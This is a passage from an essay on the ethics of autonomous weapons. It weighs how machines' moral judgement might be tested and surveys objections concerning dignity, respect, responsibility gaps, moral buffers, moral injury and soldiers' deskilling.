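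Testers should therefore score the clear cases separately and demand very few failures there. In disputed cases, they could accept any answer that a good share of the panel would defend. A machine that always gave the most permissive acceptable answer would still be a worry, because it would fire whenever good officers honestly disagreed about firing. The army would have to decide what the machine should do in those cases, and it could reasonably choose to have it hold fire.

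The choice of panel matters as much as the scoring. Officers who have fought together may agree because they share a prejudice. The Predator crew in Uruzgan would probably have agreed about the convoy. A panel that included military lawyers, medics and people from the places where the weapon will be used would be less likely to share blind spots, but it would also disagree about some cases that otherwise seemed clear.

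A machine that passes the test may only have learned to imitate the answers. Imitation may be enough for cases like those in the test, but it tends to fail in new ones. Testers can check for it by changing one detail of a story at a time. Changing the goats to sheep should not affect the answer, but having the child carry a wounded brother instead of watching the soldiers probably should. If a machine gets the original story right and these variations wrong, it has probably memorised the answer to that story.

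A machine's reasons can provide more evidence about its moral judgement than its decisions alone. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports on a study of everyday dilemmas in which each participant met three AI advisers. One agreed with both the participant's decision and their reasons, one with only the decision, and one with only the reasons. A similar design would be useful for testing weapons. A machine that spares a girl because she is a child will probably spare the next child too, but one that spares her because a shot would give away the patrol's position may kill the next child if the machine has a silencer.

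A machine cannot fairly be required to give good reasons before its decision counts as judgement, since the Rangers gave none for sparing the girl. People can also invent reasons afterwards, and a language model's explanation may be no more faithful to how it reached its answer. But the Rangers' decision was easier to trust without stated reasons, because they had grown up among people who protect children and their squad leader had watched them make other decisions. An army can judge a machine mainly by its answers, so it would need to see many more of them, in many more kinds of situation, to have similar grounds for confidence.

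## If a machine chose as well, would anything be lost?

Many critics would object to an autonomous weapon even if it passed every test an army could devise and spared people like the girl and the goatherd as reliably as the Rangers did. Philosophers call this kind of objection deontological. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, define it as one that would count against autonomous weapons even if they achieved an army's legitimate aims with the fewest possible casualties.

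A machine that chose as well as a soldier would also let the girl and the goatherd go home. If we leave aside what the weapon might do to its own side's soldiers, and whom to blame if it fails, the objection has to be about the people it does kill, such as the Taliban fighters who came up the draw towards Scharre's team.

### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who doubted that anyone could reduce moral judgement to rules, also have an argument that does not depend on the machine making mistakes:

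1. Anyone or anything that decides whom to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes something like beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness, which machines lack.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the right reasons, and there is a serious moral objection to using one.

They support the first premise with an example. A racist enlists for the chance to kill people he hates, but he obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets. Most people would not want him in their army, even though a better man would also have shot everyone he shoots. Many would also be uneasy about a sociopath who felt nothing about killing, and a machine is more like the sociopath than the racist. The just war tradition also supports them, since Augustine and Aquinas cared about a soldier's state of mind as well as his conduct.

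In their later paper with Skerker, Purves and Jenkins conceded that this objection "cuts both ways". A machine that cannot act for good reasons cannot act out of hatred either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern with motives would favour the machine. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons is preferable even to soldiers who will probably act for the right ones. James Simpson's *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024) also concludes that the original argument is unsound.

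Preferring machines to mostly decent soldiers also requires assuming that bad motives count for much more than good ones. Suppose nine soldiers out of ten kill for good reasons and one kills out of hatred, while ten machines have no motives. The machines are preferable only if hatred is more than nine times as bad as a good motive is good. Someone who cares only about avoiding bad motives will accept that, but someone who also values good ones may not. In practice the difference may be small, because many soldiers in a firefight are mainly trying to stay alive.

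Another reply is that the people who launch a weapon have reasons, even if the weapon has none. Heller argues that an autonomous weapon carries out targeting rules that people wrote, so a person, not the weapon, has decided to kill. Purves and his colleagues answer that a missile goes where someone sends it, whereas an autonomous weapon replaces a soldier who would have chosen the target. Awkwardly, their objection then applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from children but not to an ordinary one that blows up whoever steps on it, because only the first selects its victims. They accept this, and say that the lives spared by the more discriminating mine could outweigh the objection.

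Very little seems to be missing in the case of the fighters in the draw. Someone who programmed a weapon to fire on armed men attacking the patrol would have had the same reason to kill them as the Rangers, who knew nothing else about them. The argument is more persuasive when the reason to shoot or not depends on one particular person, as it did with the man on the mountain.

### The power not to shoot

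The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus rejects most of the deontological arguments but defends one of his own. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, calls it the Argument from Human Agency:

1. A soldier who has orders to kill, and is entitled to, can still decide not to.
2. This power is valuable, because killing someone is often undesirable even when it is permissible.
3. Once an autonomous weapon is on its way, it will kill whomever it selects, and nobody can go back on the decision.
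4. So something is lost when such weapons replace soldiers, and using them needs a strong justification.

The soldiers who spared a bathing or strolling enemy used this power. They did not owe him this restraint, since enemy soldiers have no right to be spared in combat. Leveringhaus replies that rights are not the whole of morality, and that pity or mercy can be a good reason to hold fire.

The imagined machine is a problem for Leveringhaus's second premise. If it spares everyone whom good soldiers would have spared, the same people live, though nobody has shown mercy. He could reply that no engineer will foresee everyone a soldier might pity. That is probably true, but then the machine doesn't choose as well as a soldier. To object to a machine that does, he would have to value the power to refuse orders for its own sake. That is harder to defend, because the same freedom lets a soldier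 shoot a prisoner against orders.

Leveringhaus considers the objection that modern weapons have already taken most of this power away. During the Kosovo war, NATO pilots flew at 15,000 feet, bombed coordinates they had been given, and never saw the people below. He replies that a pilot still has to decide whether to press the button. But the pilot cannot change his mind after pressing it, and neither can someone who fires a "fire and forget" missile. Autonomous weapons differ mostly in how long the loss of control lasts. A gunner loses control of a shell for perhaps a minute, whereas someone who sends a weapon to search a valley may lose control of it for hours, and a ceasefire could begin in the meantime.

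An operator who can call off the attack would restore the power, although Leveringhaus admits that the chance to do so may be "vanishingly small" in practice. He accepts that his argument implies many familiar weapons are morally worse than people usually assume.

Leveringhaus also accepts that saving enough lives could justify the loss of agency. He can accept this because his argument is not about dignity, which many deontologists refuse to trade against numbers of lives. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, treats agency as a component of dignity. If that is right, Leveringhaus's concession is harder to defend, because fewer casualties might no longer make up for that loss. But the power to refuse an order is plausibly part of a soldier's own dignity, though it is less clearly part of the dignity of the man he is aiming at.

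### Has anyone weighed this life?

Scharre once attended a workshop where philosophers, artists, engineers and science fiction writers discussed an imaginary algorithm for patients in a vegetative state. It would calculate whether continuing life support would do the most good, based on the patient's chance of recovery, the cost of care, the effect on the family and the value of life itself. Scharre thought its advice might be valuable to a family, but everyone at the workshop recoiled from the idea of letting it turn off life support by itself. He thinks this is partly because people want to know that someone has weighed a life before it ends.

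Changing the details helps to show that people want someone to have thought about the particular patient. Suppose the family studies the algorithm's advice for a week, then tells it to end life support if the patient's brain activity falls below a level they have chosen. The algorithm still switches off the machine, but this is much less disturbing because the family has thought about this patient. Now suppose a hospital connects the algorithm to every bed, under a policy written by careful doctors. The unease returns because, although the doctors have thought hard about patients in general, nobody has thought about this one.

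An autonomous weapon is more like the hospital's policy, but the comparison has limits. The patient threatens nobody, there is plenty of time, and his family and doctors owe him care. Scharre also says that if the patient were someone he loved, he would feel that he ought to bear the burden of deciding himself. That feeling reflects the family's duties to the patient, and nobody has such duties to an enemy who is attacking him.

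Christof Heyns, a South African professor of human rights law, based an argument about the right to life on a similar thought. He was the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016, and in 2013 he called on states to suspend the development of autonomous weapons. His argument, as he explained it to Scharre, runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing someone arbitrarily violates the right to life.
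2. A killing is arbitrary unless the decision takes full account of the circumstances.
3. Programmers cannot anticipate all the circumstances in which a weapon might use force.
4. So killing by algorithm is arbitrary.

A machine that responded to circumstances as well as the Rangers did would undermine the third premise, or at least show that soldiers' decisions are as arbitrary as the machine's. But Heyns also argued, in a passage that Heller quotes, that a human should "decide afresh" each time, even if a machine would be more accurate. His reason was that something without "morality or mortality" cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision.

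Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School who helped found a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, objects to them on grounds of dignity. He holds that every person, including an enemy soldier, is entitled to have a human decide whether to kill him. Letting a weapon decide violates that entitlement, however few mistakes the weapon makes. Asaro compares this to torture and slavery, which are wrong even when they would do more good than harm.

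An essay published by Closer to Truth argues that the wrong lies in a conscious being's being killed by something that isn't conscious. This would explain why it makes no difference how well the machine behaves. But mines aren't conscious either, so the principle would apply equally to them.

Scharre finds the argument from dignity almost bizarre from the dying soldier's point of view. He argues that there is nothing dignified about burning alive or drowning in a sinking ship, and that soldiers have never had a right to a dignified death. The victim is dead either way, he adds, and the family may not be able to tell whether a person or a machine chose the target. Heller agrees, and notes that some people might prefer to be killed by a machine, because a human killer could take pity on them and refuses to, which may add to their anguish.

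These replies don't fully answer Asaro. A man whose neighbour secretly reads his letters is wronged even if he never finds out, so the fact that victims cannot tell the difference isn't decisive. And Asaro objects to how the decision is made, which has little to do with how painful the death is. Scharre is more convincing when he points out that people already kill without considering the individual. The person who launches a cruise missile may have only coordinates that someone else chose from a satellite image.

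Leveringhaus compares an autonomous weapon to a mortar. The programmer decides that the weapon will attack enemy soldiers, and the machine only selects which one. When a mortar crew fires at an enemy position, chance determines whom the shell hits. If the shell does not violate that man's dignity, it is hard to see why the machine's choice would. A critic might answer that the mortar crew at least know what a life is worth, because they have their own to lose. But Leveringhaus doubts that the pilots over Kosovo were thinking mainly about the value of human life.

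It is reasonable to want someone to weigh each life when there is time and the decision concerns one person, as with the patient on life support and the goatherd on the mountain. Soldiers in a firefight cannot do this for everyone they shoot at. So replacing Scharre at his rifle scope with a machine would lose something that replacing a mortar crew would not, even if the goatherd never noticed the difference.

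### Respect for the enemy

Robert Sparrow has a related argument about respect. He takes it from *War and Massacre*, a 1972 article in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that people must treat each other as persons even in war. On Sparrow's account:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if the attacker recognises the target as a person, and recognises what makes him a legitimate target.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, nobody does this.
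3. So using the weapon shows profound disrespect for the people it kills.

Sparrow sees a difficulty with his second premise. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people it kills, and an officer who fires a long-range missile doesn't know who it will kill either. Skerker and colleagues add that Nagel was mainly concerned with the person under attack. An attack respects that person if it responds to something they chose to do, such as joining an army. A weapon that attacked only fighters could meet that standard.

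Sparrow therefore also appeals to convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead man no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses, and what counts as contempt depends partly on what people believe. Surveys have found widespread hostility to robots that kill, so he concludes that sending one is disrespectful. Skerker and colleagues reply that such surveys need critical scrutiny before anyone treats them as conclusive. They also note that poison gas, napalm and other weapons that people consider evil in themselves cause needless suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do.

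Sparrow's corpse example answers the point about suffering well, but his argument has another weakness. Respect for the dead is an old and stable custom, whereas most people's feelings about killer robots concern weapons they have never seen. Those feelings may change if such weapons become common, and the disrespect would then disappear even though the weapons had stayed the same.

Skerker and colleagues try to put the idea of respect on a firmer footing. They start from the common view that soldiers do not wrong each other by fighting within the rules, and explain it by an implied exchange:

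1. Soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked by the other side's soldiers, and gain permission to attack them in return.
2. People can give up such a right only to someone who can have duties, and that requires understanding the value of human life.
3. A machine cannot understand this, because it has no life of its own to value and cannot fear death.
4. An officer cannot pass his own permission on to a machine.
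5. So an officer who sends an autonomous weapon wrongs the soldiers it attacks.

They illustrate the fourth premise with a client who lets her accountant see her financial papers but has not given him permission to send them to another firm. Ordinary weapons do not raise the problem, because a soldier who fires a rifle or a missile chooses the target himself.

A reviewer posed a dilemma to Skerker and colleagues. If the machine is simple, it is only a weapon, and the officer who launches it does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could give up their rights to it. Skerker and colleagues reply, plausibly, that a sophisticated machine might follow the rules better than soldiers do, without understanding morality, because it senses more accurately and reacts faster. But they accept the reviewer's point about simple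 machines, so their account favours crude drones over careful machines, which an account of respect should not do. Their argument does not apply to a crude drone that attacks every person in an area, because the drone is only its operator's tool, yet it implies that a careful machine that spares the girl would wrong every fighter it shot.

The argument also assumes that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to fight, which Jeff McMahan denies. Among insurgents, the implied exchange covers only those who wear uniforms, carry their weapons openly and obey the rules of war, so it may not cover the Taliban fighters in the draw. Skerker and colleagues mainly want to explain why so many people feel that something is horrible about autonomous weapons, and they don't claim that their case against them is conclusive. One of the three does not share the feeling that being killed by a robot is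 worse than being killed by a terrorist.

### How much existing warfare do the arguments condemn?

The table applies each argument to four ways of fighting. The mine in the table is the American CAPTOR, which Heller describes. During the Cold War, it waited in deep water, told Soviet submarines from friendly ones by their sound, and fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine that came within range.

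| Argument | Harpy attacking a radar | CAPTOR mine | Pilot bombing from 15,000 feet | Drone selecting individual fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right reasons | Hardly applies | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| Power not to shoot | Applies in part | Applies | Applies in part | Applies |
| Someone must weigh each life | Hardly applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Respect as a convention | Does not apply | Probably does not apply | Does not apply | Applies for now |
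| Implied exchange | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies if the drone is sophisticated |

None of the arguments is a strong objection to every autonomous weapon. They have little force against the Harpy when it destroys a radar with nobody nearby. Leveringhaus expects armies to aim autonomous weapons mainly at tanks, submarines and radar stations. But weapons aimed at objects are hard to separate clearly from weapons aimed at people. A torpedo that sinks a submarine, for example, will probably kill everyone on board.

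The demand that someone weigh each life would rule out more existing warfare than the other demands would. The ICRC made a similar argument in 2018, suggesting that the user of an autonomous weapon does not apply his intent to each specific attack. Heller replies that this argument would also rule out barrage fire, which fills an area with shells instead of aiming at a particular target, and "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a suspected position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back.

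Heller takes this as a reason to reject the arguments, because states have used such weapons and tactics for decades without significant ethical objection. But long use doesn't make a practice right. Leveringhaus says that either all these forms of killing threaten human dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of them does. Someone could also take a position in between, that killing people without considering them as individuals is always regrettable, even when armies cannot avoid it, and that this is a reason not to extend the practice to cases like the goatherd's.

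### Dignity and the number of deaths

The law professor Kenneth Anderson thinks dignity is a poor reason to accept more deaths. He told Scharre that if an autonomous weapon would cause less harm, an army that refused to use it would in effect be telling the people it killed instead that they died for the sake of their human dignity.

This reply is powerful when the machine is better than soldiers at sparing people. If it is only as good, refusing to use it for the sake of dignity would cause no extra civilian deaths, but more of the soldiers it could have replaced, such as Nick and Johnny, would die. Remotely controlled robots could protect those soldiers too, so an army has to choose between dignity and its soldiers' lives mainly where remote control is impractical.

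Most of the critics hesitate to reject a machine that would choose better than a human. Asaro would still reject it. Heyns told Scharre that he did not know whether dignity and accountability were important enough to give up a weapon that saved lives. Purves and his colleagues think that a fall in civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh their objection, and Leveringhaus would require large gains. None of them says how small a gain would be too small. Their arguments give an army a reason to prefer a human when the outcomes are about equal, but letting many people die for that reason would be hard to defend.

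Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015) defends autonomous weapons on the basis of whether they redistribute risk fairly, not just how many lives they save. Suppose that ten soldiers and ten herders die in a year of patrols, and that with machines no soldiers die but 15 herders do. The machines would save five lives, but using them would probably be unfair because the herders, who may gain nothing from the patrols, would face more danger so that the soldiers could face less. Using a machine that spared herders as reliably as the Rangers did would be fair, because it would protect the soldiers and leave the herders no worse off.

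## What would happen to soldiers' responsibility and skill?

Scharre did not shoot the goatherd, but he remembers that moment more often than any other from his four combat tours, even though he saw worse things and lost friends. An autonomous weapon could spare soldiers such memories by doing the killing for them, but he writes that "someone should bear the moral burden of war", and he worries about what people would become if nobody did. His argument concerns the people who send the weapon, whereas the arguments about dignity were mostly about the people it kills.

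### Is the burden worth keeping?

Part of Scharre's case is that people become weaker moral agents when they rely on an algorithm for decisions about life and death. Peter Asaro told him that without the moral burden, "killing becomes amoral".

*Conscientious Centaurs*, by the US Navy officer Jonathan Alexander (2025), applies an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams to autonomous weapons. A truck driver, through no fault of his own, runs over a child who has darted into the road. He should feel a regret that a bystander need not feel, and most people would think less of him if he shrugged it off. The example supports Scharre up to a point, because distress can be the right response to having killed someone. But nobody would keep dangerous trucks on the road so that drivers could go on feeling regret. If killing in war is sometimes necessary, the fact that it ought to trouble whoever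 does it is a reason to want the person who launches a machine to be troubled, not a reason to give the job to a soldier instead.

Scharre also thinks the pain of killing restrains people, and calls it the only check on the worst horrors of war. His own examples are mixed. General Sherman said he was "tired and sick of war", but his army still devastated the American South. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the firebombing of Japanese cities in the Second World War, said that killing Japanese people didn't bother him very much at the time. In 1991, pictures of the "Highway of Death", where American aircraft had bombed retreating Iraqi troops, helped persuade President George H. W. Bush to end the Gulf War early. Distress, or at least embarrassment, did help stop the killing in that case, but the people who felt it were leaders watching from a distance. A similar check could work on autonomous weapons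 if they sent back pictures and someone with authority looked at them, but a drone whose communications were jammed couldn't send any.

The burden of killing can also ruin people's lives. Scharre mentions depression, addiction, broken families and suicide, and he calls it a tragedy that young soldiers carry guilt for killing that the whole nation is responsible for. The burden has value when it makes people more careful or is an honest response to what they have done. Beyond that, it is mostly harmful, and soldiers would benefit if machines reduced it.

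### Moral distance and the moral buffer

People often find it easier to harm someone they cannot see or hear, an effect known as moral distance. Dave Grossman argues that resistance to killing is strongest in hand-to-hand combat and weakest among artillery and bomber crews. He also thinks that killing is easier when people share the work. A machine-gun loader can tell himself that he only supplies ammunition, and the gunner can tell himself that he only aims where the spotter directs him. As evidence, Grossman claims that almost all machine-gun crews fired in the Second World War while most riflemen did not, but he relies on S. L. A. Marshall's unsound figure for riflemen.

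The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s are better evidence. He told participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks, which were in fact fake. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that 35% refused to continue when the learner was out of sight, compared with 70% when he was visible. The 70% figure comes from a version in which participants had to press the learner's hand onto a metal plate. When he was merely in the same room, 60% refused, still a large difference from the 35%.

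Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, argues that automation can add to the effect of distance. She uses the term "moral buffer" for a device or procedure that lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions. One of her examples is APACHE, hospital software that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it to advise doctors, but a doctor who relies on it can tell himself that the computer decided to end life support. She also criticises a military tool for planning missile strikes because its help icon was a cheerful cartoon dog.

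There is good evidence that people defer to machines. In one experiment Cummings cites, 39 of 40 participants followed incorrect automated instructions even though they could have checked them. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations of drone warfare. Participants classified unclear images as showing enemies or civilians, received an AI's assessment, and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children. Participants did not know that the AI's assessments were random, and they usually changed their minds when an assessment differed from their own.

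People who defer to a machine may still feel responsible for the result, though there is less evidence on this. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) let participants decide whether another person would receive painful shocks. Brain activity linked to empathy was lower when participants gave or passed on the order than when they delivered the shock themselves. But their sense of agency, the feeling of having caused the outcome, did not depend on whether a human or a robot carried out the order. If that holds for weapons, much of the buffer may come from giving orders, which officers have always done, and replacing the soldier with a machine may add less to it than Cummings fears.

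*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on military teams of humans and AI, suggests that operators may feel less responsible when they defer to automation and more responsible when they distrust it. It proposes asking them exactly when they stopped feeling responsible for a decision. Answers from people who operate real weapons would be more informative than most existing research, which has relied on short encounters and dilemmas with only two options, as *Robots in the moral loop* points out.

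Machines also affect how much blame other people assign. In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (*Hiding Behind Machines*, 2021) found that people could rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to another person. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes a study in which 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a general who sends an aircraft to bomb a factory. The pilot, either a man or an AI, bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Participants were fairly willing to blame the AI, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. An officer who expected to be excused would have a selfish reason to send the machine.

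Expecting to justify one's decisions can weaken the buffer. In another experiment Cummings describes, participants in a flight simulation who were told they would have to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors caused by trusting the automation and performed better overall. That is a good reason to make sure that whoever launches an autonomous weapon expects to have to explain the result.

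### Would machines spare soldiers moral injury?

Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own sense of right. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, emphasised a related cause, betrayal by someone in authority. Moral injury overlaps with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but it mainly involves guilt, shame and lost trust, whereas PTSD mainly involves fear, so even someone who was never in danger can suffer moral injury.

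Scharre's memory of the goatherd does not really fit the definition of moral injury, because he thinks he did nothing wrong. If he had shot the man and then found no radio, he would have been at serious risk of it. Scharre assumes that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons did the killing, but Alexander doubts it.

The closest evidence comes from drone crews. They are thousands of miles from the people they kill, but they may watch a man for days before they attack, and they then see relatives collect the bodies. A former commander at the Nevada base that runs many American drone missions said the fighting was "18 inches away", the distance to the screen. Alexander cites a study by Jean Otto and Bryant Webber that found no significant difference in rates of mental health diagnoses between American drone pilots and pilots of manned aircraft, and a review that found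 more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. These results show that taking people out of danger does not protect them from distress. They are weaker evidence about moral injury, because the diagnoses were of conditions such as PTSD, depression and anxiety, which can have other causes, including exhausting shifts. Drone crews also choose whom to attack, which the operator of an autonomous weapon would not do.

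Alexander argues that this operator might still feel responsible, because soldiers can become morally "enmeshed" with their machines. Bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots and sometimes held funerals for them. Some asked for a damaged robot to be repaired without replacement parts, so that it would still be the same robot, and a few soldiers risked their lives to protect one. He adds that a company commander feels responsible for what his Marines do when he is not there. If an autonomous weapon killed a family, its operator might feel like that commander, or like Williams's truck driver. Alexander also cites the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who thought that a person and a tool together form a new actor. In Latour's example, a chimpanzee and its stick jointly reach the banana. Latour's idea adds little to the argument, since soldiers could feel guilty about what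 a weapon did whether or not he was right.

Alexander presents this as a theoretical exploration and has no data on people who operate autonomous weapons. He and Cummings seem to make opposite predictions, but both could be right about the same person at different times. An operator might feel little when he launches the weapon and a great deal when he later learns whom it killed. That would be the worst combination, because the guilt would come too late to make him more careful.

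Giving the operator a veto might not help. In *War and Technology*, the military ethicist Shannon French doubts that AI advising medics on whom to treat first would spare them moral injury, because a medic who followed its advice could still wonder whether he should have overruled it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of American Patriot missile batteries had a veto but only ten seconds to use it. The batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. An operator with ten seconds and a confusing display has little control over what happens but can still blame himself for it afterwards.

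### The responsibility gap

Someone can also feel responsible without deserving any blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues that a sufficiently autonomous weapon could commit a war crime for which nobody deserves blame, a situation that philosophers call a responsibility gap. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has identified them correctly, and perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot would be tried for this. Sparrow considers who could fairly take the pilot's place:

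- **The programmers** may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it may also do things they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- **The commander** sent the weapon, but it chose whom to attack. The more it decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish him for its choices.
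- **The machine** cannot suffer, so nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment.

Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. If no one can be, he writes, an army treats its enemies like vermin. He concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical.

He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but understand too little to deserve blame. The comparison also suggests a reply. Adults who give a child a rifle or a radio are responsible for doing so, even if they cannot foresee what the child will do with it. Similarly, an officer who launches a weapon he cannot predict is responsible for taking the risk, and may deserve punishment for recklessness even if not for murder. This leaves a smaller gap, for cases in which everyone took reasonable care and the weapon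 still did something terrible.

Sparrow's argument also does not apply to most current weapons. He accepts that an officer who uses a merely unpredictable weapon is responsible for what it hits, just as an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. A drone that attacks every person it detects in an area is a weapon of this kind. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that the idea of the machine Sparrow has in mind is incoherent, because anything that makes genuine decisions must be responsible for them. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a good answer, since they make decisions but are not fully responsible for them.

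Bonnie Docherty, a Harvard law lecturer who also works for Human Rights Watch, makes a legal version of the argument that does not assume the machine has reasons of its own. A commander who launches a weapon to kill civilians commits a war crime. But she told Scharre that if the weapon kills them unexpectedly, it would be neither fair nor legally viable to hold the commander or operator responsible. The law does not treat the robot as a person. Someone injured by a self-driving car might sue the manufacturer, but militaries and their contractors are generally protected from such lawsuits in war. The victims get no justice, and the next commander has less reason to be careful. Docherty's solution is to ban fully autonomous weapons.

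Charles Dunlap, a former deputy judge advocate general of the US Air Force, replies that this is a complaint about criminal law, not about autonomous weapons. Criminal law generally requires fault, and people in war already die without anyone being at fault. In 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was descending towards them, but it was climbing. Nobody faced criminal charges, and in 1996 the United States paid $61.8 million to settle a case Iran had brought. The Pentagon also punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

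The Vincennes case supports Dunlap's argument less than it seems to, because poor automation contributed to the disaster. Cummings notes that the display did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing, so the crew had to work it out during combat. *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (2016) compares a commander in this position to the man in the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he does not understand. If a commander can only react to symbols on a screen and cannot check whether they are true, he is barely exercising judgement. So the gap can exist even when a human gives the order to fire.

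Sparrow also accepts that some accidents have no culprit, but he objects to a weapon for which this is normal. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 people in a year, 30 through crimes or negligence and 70 through honest mistakes. Machines then replace them and wrongly kill 40 people in a year, none through anyone's fault. The share of wrongful deaths with nobody to blame has risen from 70% to 100%, but the number of such deaths has fallen from 70 to 40. If blame matters mainly because it prevents deaths, the machines are better. Someone who thinks victims are owed a culprit could still object, but 70 of the soldiers' victims had no culprit either.

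Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that institutions, not the technology, create a responsibility gap when they let commanders treat a machine's output as a substitute for their own judgement. He says commanders should not use a weapon unless they can foresee roughly what it will do. He compares them to a Navy captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another through negligence. She loses her command because she was responsible for running a ship that was safe while she slept.

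This closes much of the gap, but with a different kind of responsibility. The Navy can take away a captain's ship without proving that she committed a crime, and it could do the same to an officer whose weapon killed a family, which would give officers a strong reason to be careful. The family might still think that a lost promotion is a poor substitute for a trial. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does, which they call a "blank check". This answers part of Sparrow's worry about fairness, because the person would have agreed to it. It would work only if the penalty was real and the person was free to refuse.

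Scharre points out that the law of war does not require an individual culprit for every death, and that states are also responsible for what their forces do. A state can pay compensation and change its weapons without convicting anyone. But states can be slow and grudging about taking responsibility. The United States paid compensation for the Vincennes shootdown eight years later, without admitting fault.

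### Losing the practice of judging

Assigning responsibility to commanders helps only if they can judge well. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that moral judgement is a skill that people develop through practice and can lose without it. She calls this loss moral deskilling. Aristotle held a similar view of practical wisdom. If machines decide when to shoot, soldiers may become worse at making that decision themselves and at noticing when the machine is wrong.

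People do lose other skills in this way. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). When the doctors worked without it, they found a growth of the relevant kind in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the AI arrived. French mentions another medical study in which less experienced doctors tended to defer to an AI, while senior ones trusted their own judgement. If soldiers are similar, those who have never had to judge without the machine will be the least likely to correct it.

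Spotting a growth is a perceptual skill, though, and it is less clear that combat teaches moral judgement. After the firefight in Diyala, Scharre never found out whether the shots at his group had been intentional, so he could learn little from it about judging hostile intent. Soldiers at Afghan checkpoints had a lot of practice and kept shooting families. Some of the Australians accused of murdering prisoners were very experienced. Practice seems to improve moral judgement mainly when someone corrects mistakes and bad habits, as a good squad leader does. An army that kept its soldiers but neglected this correction could also lose the skill.

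Scharre thinks that making judgement calls amid uncertainty and conflicting values is more than a skill. He writes that it "is what defines the profession", and he calls autonomous weapons a direct assault on the profession's heart. Some senior officers have said similar things. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US military, said the Pentagon was not willing to absolve humans of the decision to inflict violence.

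By contrast, the defence writer Christian Brose, whom Alexander quotes, thinks machines could take over technical tasks and leave more people free to concentrate on the ethics of war. Filler also thinks judgement would move to the officers who decide where a weapon may go and what it may attack. That job is still demanding and could still define a profession.

It is unclear where those officers would learn to do this. Scharre helped write American policy on autonomous weapons after years of deciding for himself whether people with goats were a threat. An officer who had only ever supervised machines might set a rule for herders without knowing that a rifle or a cloak is weak evidence of a threat. Armies could teach some of this through exercises and case studies, where the instructor knows who the herder was. Relying on them alone would be risky, since nobody has trained a generation of officers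 that way.

### Debriefs, refusals and records

After the patrol on which they saw the girl, Scharre's team talked about what to do if they met another civilian, and came up with the idea of searching them. That idea may never have left their unit. If a machine had been on the hillside, engineers could have studied its recordings and updated every similar weapon overnight, but only if somebody had noticed that there was something to discuss. If the machine had watched a child walk past and held fire, engineers would have seen only an uneventful half hour in its log. The Rangers talked about the girl because they had nearly been overrun and wanted to do better next time.

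Soldiers can also refuse to fire. French retells a story about Michael Campbell, a Marine colonel in Somalia in 1992, whose superiors ordered him to destroy three tanks beside a poor neighbourhood. The turrets turned towards his unit, and his men urgently asked to shoot first. Something made him hesitate, and he refused. Then the hatches opened and children who had been playing in the abandoned tanks climbed out. French thinks Campbell would have found it harder to refuse if an AI had labelled the tanks as urgent targets. Refusing was also a gamble, because enemy crews might have killed some of his men while he waited.

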